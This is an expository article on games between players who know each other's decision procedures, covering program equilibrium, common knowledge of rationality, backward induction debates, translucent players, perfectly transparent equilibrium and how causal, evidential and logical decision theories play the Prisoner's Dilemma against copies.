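# Games Between Players Who Know Each Other's Decision Procedures, Including Program Equilibrium

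## The problem, the two running games and the steps of the analysis

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several players each make a choice, and what each player gets depends on all the choices. In the standard theory, the players know the rules and one another's preferences, but not how the others reach their decisions. Some theorists study players who do know how the others decide, because they can read or run the others' source code, or because they know the others are copies of themselves. Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 all wrote about games between programs that read each other. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a set of such programs in which no player would gain by replacing only their own. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call the field open-source game theory in *Cooperative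 and uncooperative institution designs*.

The most common game in this literature is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players play once, and each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The usual conclusion is that rational players will defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) asks whether defecting is still the obviously correct strategy when each player is an algorithm that can read its opponent's source code, and its own, before the game.

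The usual argument for defecting holds the other player's action fixed and compares one's own two options, and defecting is better each time. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, therefore limits the argument to players who are "opaque" to each other. If the opponent's program can read one's own, changing one's program may change the opponent's action, so that action can't be held fixed. If the opponent's program does whatever it finds that one's own will do, then either both players cooperate or both defect, and cooperating is better. If it does the opposite, defecting gives the best result in the game and cooperating gives the worst. Whether to defect therefore depends on which programs are possible and what each can find out about the other.

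### The two games

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each of whom can go free by confessing if the other stays silent. Critch's version has the following payoffs, with Row's first in each pair.

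| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who switches from cooperating to defecting raises their own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. The payoffs measure how much a player likes an outcome, all things considered, so if defecting would damage a player's reputation, the table already reflects that. The sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order, because some players randomize their choice, and an even chance of 3 or 0 is worth 1.5.

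In the Ultimatum Game, two players have $10 to divide. The Proposer offers the Responder a whole number of dollars, from 0 to 10. The Responder sees the offer and accepts or rejects it. If she accepts, she gets the amount offered and the Proposer keeps the rest. If she rejects, both get nothing. They play once, and each player's payoff is the number of dollars that player receives.

That last clause is an assumption about the players. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, warns against assuming without evidence that players are "selfish and greedy". His example is a television show in which two contestants each choose to split or steal a prize. The prize amounts alone don't determine which choice is rational, since a contestant may prefer an even split to taking everything. In experiments with the Ultimatum Game, people often turn down low offers. A Responder who would rather have nothing than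 let the Proposer keep $9 has different payoffs from one who cares only about money, and so is playing a different game.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the problem is reaching an outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection. In the Ultimatum Game, almost any agreement is better for both players than none, and the problem is how to divide the money.

### Basic concepts

*Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines a strategy as a complete plan, with a choice for every point at which the player might have to move, including points that play never reaches. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a strategy is one of the two actions. In the Ultimatum Game, the Proposer has eleven strategies, one for each offer. The Responder needs an answer to each of the eleven offers, which gives her 2¹¹ = 2,048 strategies. "Accept $4 or more, reject less" is one of them. A player may also randomise between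 strategies, which game theorists call playing a mixed strategy.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest possible payoff, given what the others do. If the Responder accepts $4 or more and rejects anything less, the Proposer's best response is to offer $4 and keep $6.

One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, since it gives 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Row needs to know only her own payoffs to see this. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never gives a lower payoff and gives a higher one in at least one case. For the Responder, "accept every offer" weakly dominates "accept $4 or more, reject less". The two plans earn the same if the offer is nothing or at least $4, but if it is $1, $2 or $3, the first plan earns that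 amount and the second earns nothing.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, while the Ultimatum Game has many. If the Proposer offers $4 and the Responder accepts only $4 or more, neither can gain by changing alone. The same is true of any other whole-dollar amount from $0 to $10. Even the Proposer offering nothing and the Responder rejecting everything is an equilibrium.

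Many of these equilibria rest on threats that the Responder would have no reason to carry out. Reinhard Selten's stricter concept, subgame perfection, excludes such equilibria. It requires the players' strategies to be best responses to each other from every point in the game onward, whether or not play reaches it. Suppose the Proposer offers $3 to the Responder who planned to reject anything below $4. She must choose between $3 and nothing, so rejecting is not a best response, and the equilibrium at $4 is not subgame perfect. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the Responder accepts every positive offer and may accept or reject an offer of zero. If neither player randomises, the Proposer offers zero if she would accept it and $1 if she would not. Theorists find these equilibria by backward induction, which means working out the last move first and then the move before it.

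A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player, given that the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because the worst Column can do to Row is defect, and Row's best response gives Row a payoff of 1. In the Ultimatum Game it is 0 for both players, because the Responder can reject every offer and the Proposer can offer nothing.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome is better for some player and worse for none. Mutual defection is not efficient, because both players prefer mutual cooperation. Tossing a coin to decide who defects alone would not improve on mutual cooperation, because each player would get 1.5 on average instead of 2. In the Ultimatum Game, the efficient outcomes are exactly those in which the players reach an agreement.

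### Five ways to know how the other player decides

The phrase "knowing the other's decision procedure" can refer to at least five states of knowledge, and theorists reach different conclusions depending on which one they assume.

A player may know only that the other is rational, meaning that the other always picks the option with the highest expected payoff. To predict the other's choice, the player also needs to know the other's payoffs. A Proposer who knows that the Responder is rational and cares only about dollars can predict that she will accept $1, even if he doesn't know how she reaches that decision. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same knowledge doesn't affect a player's choice, because each player already has a dominant strategy. Game theorists usually assume common knowledge of rationality, a stronger condition in which everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that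 everyone knows it, and so on.

A player may instead know the other's strategy, the finished plan, without knowing how the other arrived at it. A Proposer who knows that the Responder accepts only offers of $4 or more will offer $4. If Row knows that Column will cooperate, she gets 3 by defecting. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, Column's strategy is just an action, and it does not depend on who Row is or how she thinks.

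A program may cooperate with some opponents and defect against others, depending on what it reads in their source code. Anyone who reads the program learns its rule for every possible opponent, but must still work out what the rule implies for a particular one, which can be hard. Critch, Dennis and Russell give a very small example. A program whose only instruction is to defect will obviously defect, but a formal proof of this takes more than ten characters to write, so a program that searches only through proofs of ten characters or fewer will never find it. Critch and colleagues have institutions in mind as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws.

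A player may instead be able to run the other player's program, giving it the player's own code as input and seeing which action it outputs, without needing to understand why. A player can do this even without being able to read the program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, mention AI models that outsiders can query without access to the internal numbers that determine their behaviour. For deterministic programs, a completed run establishes the opponent's action as firmly as a proof does, and Duclaux and colleagues describe simulation and proof as "two sides of the same coin". But if each program starts by running the other, every run starts another run and neither program reaches a decision. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that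 simulate each other.

A player may also know only that its opponent is a copy of itself, without knowing the code they share. If the copies don't randomize and receive the same input, they will do the same thing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they will therefore get either 2 each or 1 each. A player learns much less from this in the Ultimatum Game, because one copy makes an offer and the other answers it, and the same program may offer little as Proposer and reject low offers as Responder. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it is rational to cooperate with one's copy. Their answers depend on their decision theories, which are rules for choosing an act based on its likely outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, note that this debate has mostly been about exact copies, with only informal discussion of opponents who are similar but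 not identical.

A player can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A program that always cooperates has code that is easy to read, but it is not rational in the game theorist's sense. Two copies might recognise each other by a label without having access to any code. The knowledge can also be one-sided, as when Column reads Row's program and Row knows nothing about Column's.

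### Who is choosing

When programs play a game, the decision-maker could be either the designer who picks a program or the program as it runs. Critch, Dennis and Russell describe a higher-level game between the designers, called a program game. Each designer submits a program, the programs read each other, and each then picks an action in the base game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ordinary game theory applies unchanged to the designers, whose strategies are programs. A designer who considers switching to another program has to account for the fact that the opponent's program will read the new one and may act differently. The designers may choose at random among programs, as in a related 2010 model by Adam Kalai and colleagues, or the programs may randomise as they run, as Tennenholtz allowed.

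The position of the running program is less clear. Suppose a Responder's designer wrote "reject anything under $5", and an offer of $1 arrives. Rejecting it now forfeits a dollar, so subgame perfection rules that out. But the designer wrote the rule before there was any offer, and had to consider what a Proposer would offer after reading it. Critch remarks that the timing in such cases is unusual, because a program that gains from its opponent foreseeing its cooperation begins to gain before it outputs the cooperative action.

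The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for human players whose intentions are visible to each other. If a player announces that she will cooperate on some condition, it is unclear why anyone should expect her to do so once she would do better by ignoring the announcement. The entry finds conditional strategies more convincing when the question is how to design a player, and the strategy is an algorithm that makes the player what it is, not an intention the player might drop. This removes the worry for a program with a fixed rule, but not for one whose rule is to work out the best action at the time. That program's behaviour depends on what it counts as best, which is again a matter of decision theory. Theorists can also take the designer's point of view when nobody designed the player. Oesterheld and colleagues, for example, refer to the "actual or hypothetical"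 principals on whose behalf the policies act.

### The steps of the analysis

To work out what happens between players who know each other's procedures, one can take the following steps in order.

1. Fix what the players know. This means choosing among the five kinds of knowledge, and saying whether both players have it and whether each knows that the other does.
2. See what rationality alone implies. Delete the strategies that no rational player would use, then those that no rational player would use against such players, and so on, and look at what remains.
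3. Fix the players' decision theory. Two copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma may reason differently depending on whether they treat the other's action as independent of their own.
4. Find programs whose behaviour is well defined. If Row's program does the same as Column's and Column's does the opposite of Row's, no pair of actions satisfies both. If each imitates the other, two pairs of actions do, and nothing decides between them.
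5. Check for profitable deviations. Given one program for each player, ask whether either designer could get more by submitting a different one.
6. Deal with the many equilibria that remain. A Proposer who offers $4 and a Responder who accepts only $6 or more are each playing their part in some equilibrium of the Ultimatum Game, but not in the same one, and both go home with nothing.

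## What common knowledge of rationality does and does not force

In epistemic game theory, which studies what players believe about each other, a rational player calculates her expected payoffs from her own beliefs about what the others will do. Those beliefs may be wrong. A Responder who is certain that the Proposer will offer $6 can rationally plan to reject anything less, even if the Proposer is about to offer $4.

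Common knowledge of rationality limits these beliefs. If Row knows that Column is rational, she can't expect Column to make a choice that would be bad whatever Column believed. If she also knows that Column knows that she is rational, she can't expect Column to rely on her making such a choice, and so on. In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently proposed the term "rationalizable" for the strategies that remain. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief that gives weight only to the other players' rationalizable strategies.

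### Deleting dominated strategies

With two players, one can find these strategies by deleting every strictly dominated strategy, then deleting those that are strictly dominated in the smaller game, and repeating until no remaining strategy is strictly dominated. This works because a strategy fails to be a best response to any belief exactly when some other strategy, possibly a mixed one, strictly dominates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives an example with the following payoffs, Ann's first.

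| | Bob: left | Bob: centre | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: middle | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Ann: bottom | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Bob always gets 0 from "right" and more from "left", so he won't play "right" if he is rational. Ann has a reason to play "bottom" only if Bob might play "right". If she knows he is rational, she knows that "bottom" will give her 0 and "top" at least 1. No other strategies can be ruled out this way, so four outcomes remain. In two of them, the players have guessed wrongly about each other. For example, Ann may play "top" because she expects "left", while Bob plays "centre" because he expects "middle", and each gets 1 instead of 3.

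Brandenburger and Dekel in 1987, and Tan and Werlang in 1988, proved that this procedure gives exactly the right answer. If the players are rational and commonly believe that they are, they play strategies that survive the deletion. Conversely, for any combination of surviving strategies, one can describe beliefs under which rational players with common belief in rationality would play it. (Belief here means assigning probability 1.)

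In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the deletion takes one round and leaves only mutual defection, because defecting strictly dominates cooperating.

The argument requires Row to believe that Column's choice doesn't depend on hers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes explicit. If she expects Column to match her, cooperating is her best choice even though it is strictly dominated.

By contrast, when the Ultimatum Game is written as a table and the players choose simultaneously, deleting strictly dominated strategies removes nothing. The table has 11 rows for the Proposer's offers and 2,048 columns for the Responder's plans. No plan is strictly dominated, because every plan earns the Responder nothing if the offer is $0. No offer is strictly dominated either, because every offer earns the Proposer nothing if the Responder rejects everything. All 22,528 combinations are therefore consistent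 with common knowledge of rationality, including those in which the Proposer offers all $10 and the Responder refuses it.

Removing the $0 offer changes little. If offers start at $1, the Responder has 1,024 plans, and only "reject everything" is eliminated, because "accept everything" now strictly dominates it. "Reject below $5" remains, because a Responder who is certain that the offer will be at least $5 loses nothing by planning to refuse lower offers.

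### Weak dominance and caution

"Reject below $5" is still weakly dominated by "accept everything", and a rational player would avoid it if she were also cautious, meaning that her beliefs gave every possibility some probability. A strategy is weakly dominated exactly when it is not a best response to any such belief. A Responder who thinks an offer of $3 has even a tiny chance of arriving does better by planning to accept it.

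Now suppose both players delete all their weakly dominated strategies in each round. In the first round, the Responder keeps two plans, which both accept every positive offer and differ only at $0. The Proposer gives up offering $10, which earns him nothing whatever she does. In the second round, he gives up every offer from $2 to $9, because she is certain to accept $1 and that leaves him more. He can still offer $0 or $1. Offering $1 gets him $9 for certain, so he prefers to offer $0 only if he thinks the probability that she would accept it is above 90%.

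This looks like the backward-induction answer, but the reasoning undermines itself. The Responder planned to accept $3 because the Proposer might offer it, and she loses that reason once she works out that the Proposer will offer $0 or $1. In 1992, Larry Samuelson proved that for a small two-player game, no model of the usual kind makes it common knowledge that the players avoid weakly dominated strategies while leaving them with no further knowledge of each other's choices. Later theorists found ways around the problem. In one, a player ranks her beliefs in layers, so she can treat an offer of $3 as infinitely unlikely without ruling it out. The result of repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies can also depend on the order of deletion, which never happens with strict dominance. Caution is therefore a further assumption about the players and needs its own defence.

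### From rationality to equilibrium

The assumptions so far don't require the players' beliefs to agree. In 1987 Robert Aumann added a common prior: all the players started with the same probabilities for everything that might happen, including their own choices. Their beliefs now differ only because they have received different private information. If they are also rational in every possible situation, their play forms what he called a correlated equilibrium. Each player acts on a private signal, the signals may be correlated, and no player can gain by being the only one to act differently. If the signals are independent, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies.

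A common prior changes nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since defecting is better after any signal. In the Ultimatum Game, it implies that rational players turn down a positive offer with probability zero. Suppose there were a positive probability that the Proposer offers $4 while the Responder plans to refuse it. Because she shares the prior, she must give that offer some probability while planning to refuse it, and then she would do better to accept. The players can still reach any whole-dollar division of the money, because each one is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium.

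Aumann and Adam Brandenburger asked in 1995 what Nash equilibrium itself requires. Two rational players who don't randomise are in equilibrium if each knows what the other will do, even if neither knows that the other is rational. Each is then playing a best response to the other's actual choice, which is the definition of Nash equilibrium.

Mixed strategies require more assumptions. Aumann and Brandenburger treat the probabilities in a mixed strategy as the other players' uncertainty about a player who doesn't actually randomise. Their general result assumes that the players have a common prior under which they choose independently, that everyone is rational and certain that the others are, and that everyone's beliefs about the others' choices are common knowledge. These beliefs then form a Nash equilibrium, although the actual choices need not.

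Common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for Nash equilibrium. Being right about the other player is the harder requirement, and critics have asked how people who choose simultaneously could know each other's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions shared history and culture as possible sources of this knowledge. Access to the other player's program is another possible source, but a program that responds to what it reads can't be treated as a fixed action.

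### Games played in turns

In the Ultimatum Game described earlier, the Responder sees the offer before she answers. One can therefore require, as subgame perfection does, that a rational player's plan be good even at points that play never reaches. Theorists call this substantive rationality. In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Aumann proved that if players have common knowledge of substantive rationality and can see all earlier moves, then play follows backward induction.

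His proof assumed that the game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium. According to *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022), it is enough that the game has no "relevant ties", which roughly means that the player whose turn it is is never indifferent between two outcomes that are still possible. The $10 game has such ties, so one has to work through it directly.

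A substantively rational Responder accepts every positive offer, so the Proposer offers either $1 or nothing, as in the subgame-perfect equilibria. But he can't infer from her rationality how she will answer an offer of $0. He may offer $0 because he expects her to accept, and he may be wrong. Common knowledge of rationality therefore allows three results: she accepts $1, she accepts $0, or she refuses $0 and both get nothing. If the smallest possible offer is $1, the only possible result is that he keeps $9 and she gets $1.

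This conclusion depends on requiring rationality at points that play never reaches. Suppose it is common knowledge only that everyone will choose rationally at the points they actually reach. The Proposer might know that the Responder would refuse anything below $5, and so offer $5, which she accepts. Both have chosen rationally wherever they had to choose. Refusing $3 would have been irrational, but she was never offered $3. The weaker assumption is enough in some other games. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, proved that it leads to the backward-induction outcome in Robert Rosenthal's centipede game, in which players take turns deciding whether to end the game.

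### What to believe after an unexpected move

The main objection to Aumann's theorem concerns games with at least three moves. In the Ultimatum Game the Responder moves last, so an unexpectedly generous offer may puzzle her but gives her no reason to refuse it. Deciding how to respond to an unexpected move is harder for a player who still has to predict someone else's move.

In each of two games, Ann moves, then Bob, then Ann again. Whoever is moving can stop the game or let it continue. The left-hand game is a short centipede game, and in the right-hand game the players always get the same payoff as each other.

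| Where play ends | Centipede game (Ann, Bob) | Shared-interest game (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Bob stops | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Ann stops at her second move | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Nobody stops | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

In the centipede game, Ann would stop at her last move to get 3 instead of 2. Bob would therefore stop at his, to get 2 instead of 1. So Ann stops at once and gets 1, although both would do better if nobody stopped.

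Suppose, however, that Ann lets the game continue. Bob had been certain that she was rational, that she knew he was, and so on, and could infer that she would stop. So something he was certain of is false. Philip Reny, Cristina Bicchieri and others concluded that common knowledge of rationality can't hold at such a point. Reny argued that it can hold throughout a game only in trivial cases, where the backward induction path reaches every decision point.

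Bob now needs a new view of Ann, perhaps that she lets games continue when she shouldn't. If he thinks the chance that she will do it again at her last move is more than one in three, he should continue too, since he then gets 4 if she continues and 1 if she stops. But a rational Ann could foresee this and continue at the start on purpose, hoping to stop later with 3. Her surprising move would then have been rational. Ken Binmore, who had questioned backward induction in 1987, later wrote that theorists had generally come to accept his main claim, that rational players wouldn't necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies after a deviation.

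Aumann's theorem avoids the contradiction because it concerns what the players know before the game begins. They can know that Bob will never have to move and still ask whether the move he plans is a good one. The critics reply that the plan should be judged by what Bob would believe if he did have to move.

Robert Stalnaker developed the second view into a result opposed to Aumann's. In the shared-interest game, for example, backward induction leads Ann to continue, Bob to continue and Ann to continue again, and each gets 3. But suppose that Ann plans to stop at once and Bob expects her to. If she continued instead, he might think it possible that she would stop at her last move, leaving him with 0. With that belief, he could rationally stop and take 1. Ann knows this, so she stops at once and takes 2. Both players have a rational plan at every point, given what they would believe there,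 and all of this can be common knowledge, yet they miss the outcome that both like best.

At a 1998 conference, Aumann stated that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction, and Stalnaker then stated that it does not. Joseph Halpern, in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, explains how both theorems can be correct. A substantively rational player would choose rationally at any given point if play were to reach it. Aumann and Stalnaker interpret this "if" differently. Aumann judges the choice by what the player actually knows at the start, while Stalnaker judges it by what the player would believe in the closest situation in which play does reach that point.

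Halpern's model has a rule that picks out this closest situation for each point in the game. In that situation, play reaches the point, and everyone's strategy from there on is the same as in the original situation. If play was going to reach the point anyway, nothing changes. Otherwise, the players' beliefs may change, which is enough to prove Stalnaker's result. Aumann's result follows if we add the condition that a surprise never makes a player consider new possibilities for how the others will play from there on. In the shared-interest game, Bob would then remain certain that Ann will continue at her last move, so he would continue too.

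Under this condition, the players have common knowledge of future rationality, so whatever has happened, they treat the rest of the game as a new game between rational players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as acceptable after one surprise but less so in a game with frequent surprises. Access to Ann's program wouldn't remove the difficulty. If her program specifies that she will stop at once and the game continues, either Bob has misread the program or it has malfunctioned, and he has to decide whether to rely on it to predict her last move.

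Some later work tries to settle or avoid the disagreement. *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), by one of Aumann's opponents, argues that Aumann's claim can be justified by suitably redefining "knowledge". Bonanno, in *Rational play in games*, specifies the players' beliefs only at the points that play reaches, so the analysis needs no counterfactuals.

### Translucent players

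Aumann and Stalnaker disagree about how beliefs change after a move that the other player has seen. In the Prisoner's Dilemma neither player sees the other's move, and the standard argument assumes that if Row had chosen differently, Column would still have made the same choice. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) drops this assumption. A "translucent" player may believe that if she changed her strategy, the others would change theirs.

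In one example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain r, and being sued costs a large amount p. The firms decide in private, but each believes that its decision will leak with probability ε, and that the other firm will sue if it learns that it is about to be sued. If pε is greater than r, neither firm sues.

The same calculation works for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Row expects Column to cooperate, but thinks that if she switched to defecting, Column would notice with probability ε and defect too. Cooperating gives her 2. Defecting gives her 3 if Column doesn't notice and 1 if Column does, or 3 − 2ε on average. She does at least as well by cooperating if ε is one half or more. If the gain from defecting were smaller or the loss from being noticed were larger, a much smaller ε would be enough.

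In the general model, each player has beliefs about what the others are doing and about what they would do if she switched to each of her other strategies. She is rational if her expected payoff is at least as high as it would be if she switched to any other strategy, with each switch judged by what she believes the others would do in that case. Halpern and Pass strengthen common knowledge of rationality for this setting to a condition they call common counterfactual belief of rationality. Each player must be rational and must believe that the others would still be rational even if she switched. Each must also believe that the others would still believe this, and so on.

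Which strategies the players can choose depends on what they may believe would happen if they switched. If they must believe that the others' strategies and beliefs would stay the same, they can play exactly the rationalizable strategies, as in the standard theory. If they may believe anything about the effects of switching, fewer strategies can be ruled out, because a player can justify a strategy by believing that the others are now doing what suits her best and would do what suits her least if she switched. This justification fails only if the worst payoff from some other strategy is higher than the best payoff from her current one. Halpern and Pass call the current strategy minimax dominated in that case, and prove that the strategies that survive repeated deletion of minimax dominated ones are exactly those consistent with their condition.

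| Row's strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Worst payoff | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 |

Defecting guarantees only 1, which is less than the 2 that Row may get by cooperating, so cooperating survives. Defecting survives too, so all four outcomes are possible. One player can cooperate while the other defects, because players can still be wrong about each other. If each also knows what the other is doing, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain, because a player who knows that she is about to get 0 could get at least 1 by defecting, whatever the other player did in response.

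In the Ultimatum Game written as a table, this test again removes nothing, because no strategy guarantees either player more than $0. In other games it can remove all but one strategy. Halpern and Pass describe a game in which two players each name a whole number from 1 to k. Both get the lower number, and the player who named the higher one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 never gives more than 1, and any other number gives at least 1.5, so the test removes 1. It then removes 2 for the same reason, and so on until only k remains.

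Halpern and Pass also compare their results with Tennenholtz's program equilibria, in which programs can punish a deviating opponent in a way that also hurts the punisher. Translucent players can't rely on such a punishment if they believe that the others would remain rational after a switch, so fewer outcomes are possible. Halpern and Pass show that this belief explains the difference. If the players know each other's strategies and have only common belief in each other's actual rationality, they can sustain every outcome that gives each player at least what that player can guarantee. The model also doesn't assume that the players know each other's programs. It leaves open where the beliefs about switching come from, and two players who both meet all its conditions may cooperate or defect depending on what they believe.

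### The perfectly transparent equilibrium

We can get a definite answer by specifying exactly what would happen if a player chose differently. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) makes two assumptions. The first is that the players are rational in every possible world, including those in which one of them has chosen differently. Halpern and Pass required only that the other players would remain rational if one switched, while Fourny requires it of the player who switches too. The second is that the players know each other's strategies in every possible world, so if Row had chosen differently, Column would have predicted that choice instead.

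His procedure deletes individual outcomes, whereas the earlier ones deleted whole strategies. Each round, it computes the highest payoff each player can guarantee, counting only the outcomes that remain, and then deletes every outcome that gives some player less than that player's guaranteed amount. An outcome that survives every round is a perfectly transparent equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, before any outcomes are ruled out, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting. This rules out the two outcomes in which one player gets 0, since a player who foresaw getting 0 would have defected. Now suppose the players are heading for mutual defection, and Row asks what would have happened if she had cooperated. She would still have been rational and would still have known the outcome, so she could not have ended up with 0. The only other outcome in which she cooperates is mutual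 cooperation, which would have given her 2 instead of 1. Defecting was therefore irrational, so mutual defection is ruled out too.

Only mutual cooperation is left, and Fourny checks separately that it is rational. If Row had defected, Column would have foreseen it and defected too rather than accept a payoff of 0, so Row would have got 1 instead of 2. In symmetric games such as this one, the equilibrium, when it exists, agrees with Douglas Hofstadter's superrationality, the idea that identical reasoners should expect to make identical choices. Fourny's argument doesn't use symmetry, so it also applies to games where the players have different options or payoffs.

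Fourny proves that a game has at most one perfectly transparent equilibrium and that any such equilibrium is Pareto efficient. But some games, such as Chicken, have none. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. They get 2 each if both swerve and 0 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Each can guarantee 1 by swerving, so the first round deletes the crash. Going straight then seems to guarantee 3, because the only remaining outcomes in which a driver goes straight are those where the other swerves. No outcome gives 3 to both, so the next round deletes all the remaining outcomes. Of about 12 million games tested with three strategies for each player, about 9 million had a perfectly transparent equilibrium.

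The method also does not allow players to randomise, and it requires that no player be indifferent between any two outcomes. The Ultimatum Game fails the second condition because every refusal gives both players nothing. Fourny suggests breaking ties by adding small amounts to the payoffs, but in the Ultimatum Game the choice of amounts would matter, because it would determine whether the Responder slightly prefers refusing $0 or accepting it.

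A more basic problem is that players may be unable to satisfy the assumptions. Fourny conjectures that players can't simultaneously be rational, know each other's strategies and be perfect logicians in every possible world. He points out that the players need only believe that his two assumptions hold, and will then act accordingly even if they are mistaken. Programs that read each other don't automatically satisfy the assumptions. Each program can read what the other does now, but nothing ensures that both would still be rational and predict each other correctly if one player had submitted a different program. Fourny leaves open how to design a program game that matches his assumptions.

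In the Prisoner's Dilemma, common knowledge of rationality leads to mutual defection if each player takes the other's choice as fixed, while Fourny's stronger assumptions lead to mutual cooperation. If each player may believe anything about how the other would respond to a change in her own action, either action can be rational. An argument from rationality to a particular outcome is therefore incomplete without an assumption about what each player thinks would have happened if she had chosen differently.

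## How the outcome depends on the players' decision theory

If Row and Column are exact copies, they will make the same choice, so each will get 2 if they cooperate or 1 if they defect. But Row's choice has no effect on Column's, and defecting is still her dominant strategy. Decision theorists disagree about which of these facts should determine what Row does.

### What each theory maximises

According to all the main decision theories, Row should choose the act with the highest expected payoff. She calculates an act's expected payoff by multiplying her payoff in each possible outcome by a probability and adding up the results. The theories differ in which probability she should use. In the formulas below, u(a, b) is Row's payoff if she does a and Column does b, and Σ means the sum over everything Column might do.

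Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what Row's act would cause. When the players choose simultaneously and in private, her act has no effect on Column's, so the probability of b is the same whatever she does. She maximises

Σ P(b) × u(a, b).

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses P(b | a), the probability of b given that Row does a. If her act is evidence about Column's, this probability changes from one act to another. She maximises

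Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b),

which means choosing the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out.

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories that treat Row's choice as the output of a procedure. A copy of Row runs the same procedure, and so does an accurate simulation of her. Row supposes that the procedure outputs a, works out what would follow everywhere it runs, and maximises

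Σ P(b if the procedure outputs a) × u(a, b).

LDT differs from EDT in ignoring any correlation between the two acts that doesn't depend on the procedure's output.

The two best-known members of the family are functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, and updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In its basic form, functional decision theory picks the best output for the situation the player is in, given everything she has observed. Updateless decision theory picks a whole policy, with an act for every possible observation, and evaluates it using the probabilities she had before she observed anything. (Some versions of functional decision theory also choose whole policies, so the boundary is not sharp.)

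Suppose a fair coin selects one of two copies of the same player, and the selected copy may give up $1 so that the other receives $10. Each cares only about her own money. Once Row learns that she has been selected, giving can only cost her $1, so she refuses if she follows basic functional decision theory. Before the toss, a shared policy of giving had an expected value of $4.50 for her (half of $10 minus half of $1), so she gives if she follows updateless decision theory. The two theories agree in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players observe nothing before they choose, but they can disagree in the Ultimatum Game, where the Responder sees an offer first.

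### Playing against a near-copy

Now suppose Column is a near-copy who makes the same choice as Row with probability p, whichever choice she makes. If Row follows EDT, she expects cooperating to give her 2 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of 2p. She expects defecting to give her 1 with probability p and 3 with probability 1 − p, an average of 3 − 2p. She therefore cooperates if p is above 3/4.

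| Probability of a match (p) | Cooperating (2p) | Defecting (3 − 2p) | EDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Defect |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Either |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | Cooperate |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |

More generally, EDT favours cooperating if Column's probability of cooperating is more than 0.5 higher when Row cooperates than when she defects. Translucent players, who think that the other might notice a switch, needed the same difference. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation gave each player 10 and defecting against a cooperator gave the defector 11, EDT would favour cooperating at any p above 0.55.

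A Row player who follows CDT defects at every p, because CDT treats Column's choice as fixed, and defecting then gets Row 1 more than cooperating, whatever Column does. Two exact copies who follow CDT therefore get 1 each, while two who follow EDT get 2 each.

LDT agrees with EDT about exact copies. If the procedure outputs "cooperate", both players cooperate and Row gets 2. If it outputs "defect", she gets 1.

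When Column is only similar to Row, LDT's recommendation depends on why their choices match as well as on p. Suppose there is a probability s that Column is an exact copy of Row, and that otherwise Column is a stranger whose choice has nothing to do with Row's. Cooperating raises Row's payoff by 1 if Column is a copy and lowers it by 1 if Column is a stranger, so both EDT and LDT favour cooperating if s is above one half. But suppose the players reason in unrelated ways, and their choices match only because they grew up with the same customs. EDT still counts this correlation, but LDT ignores it because changing the output of Row's procedure wouldn't change the output of Column's.

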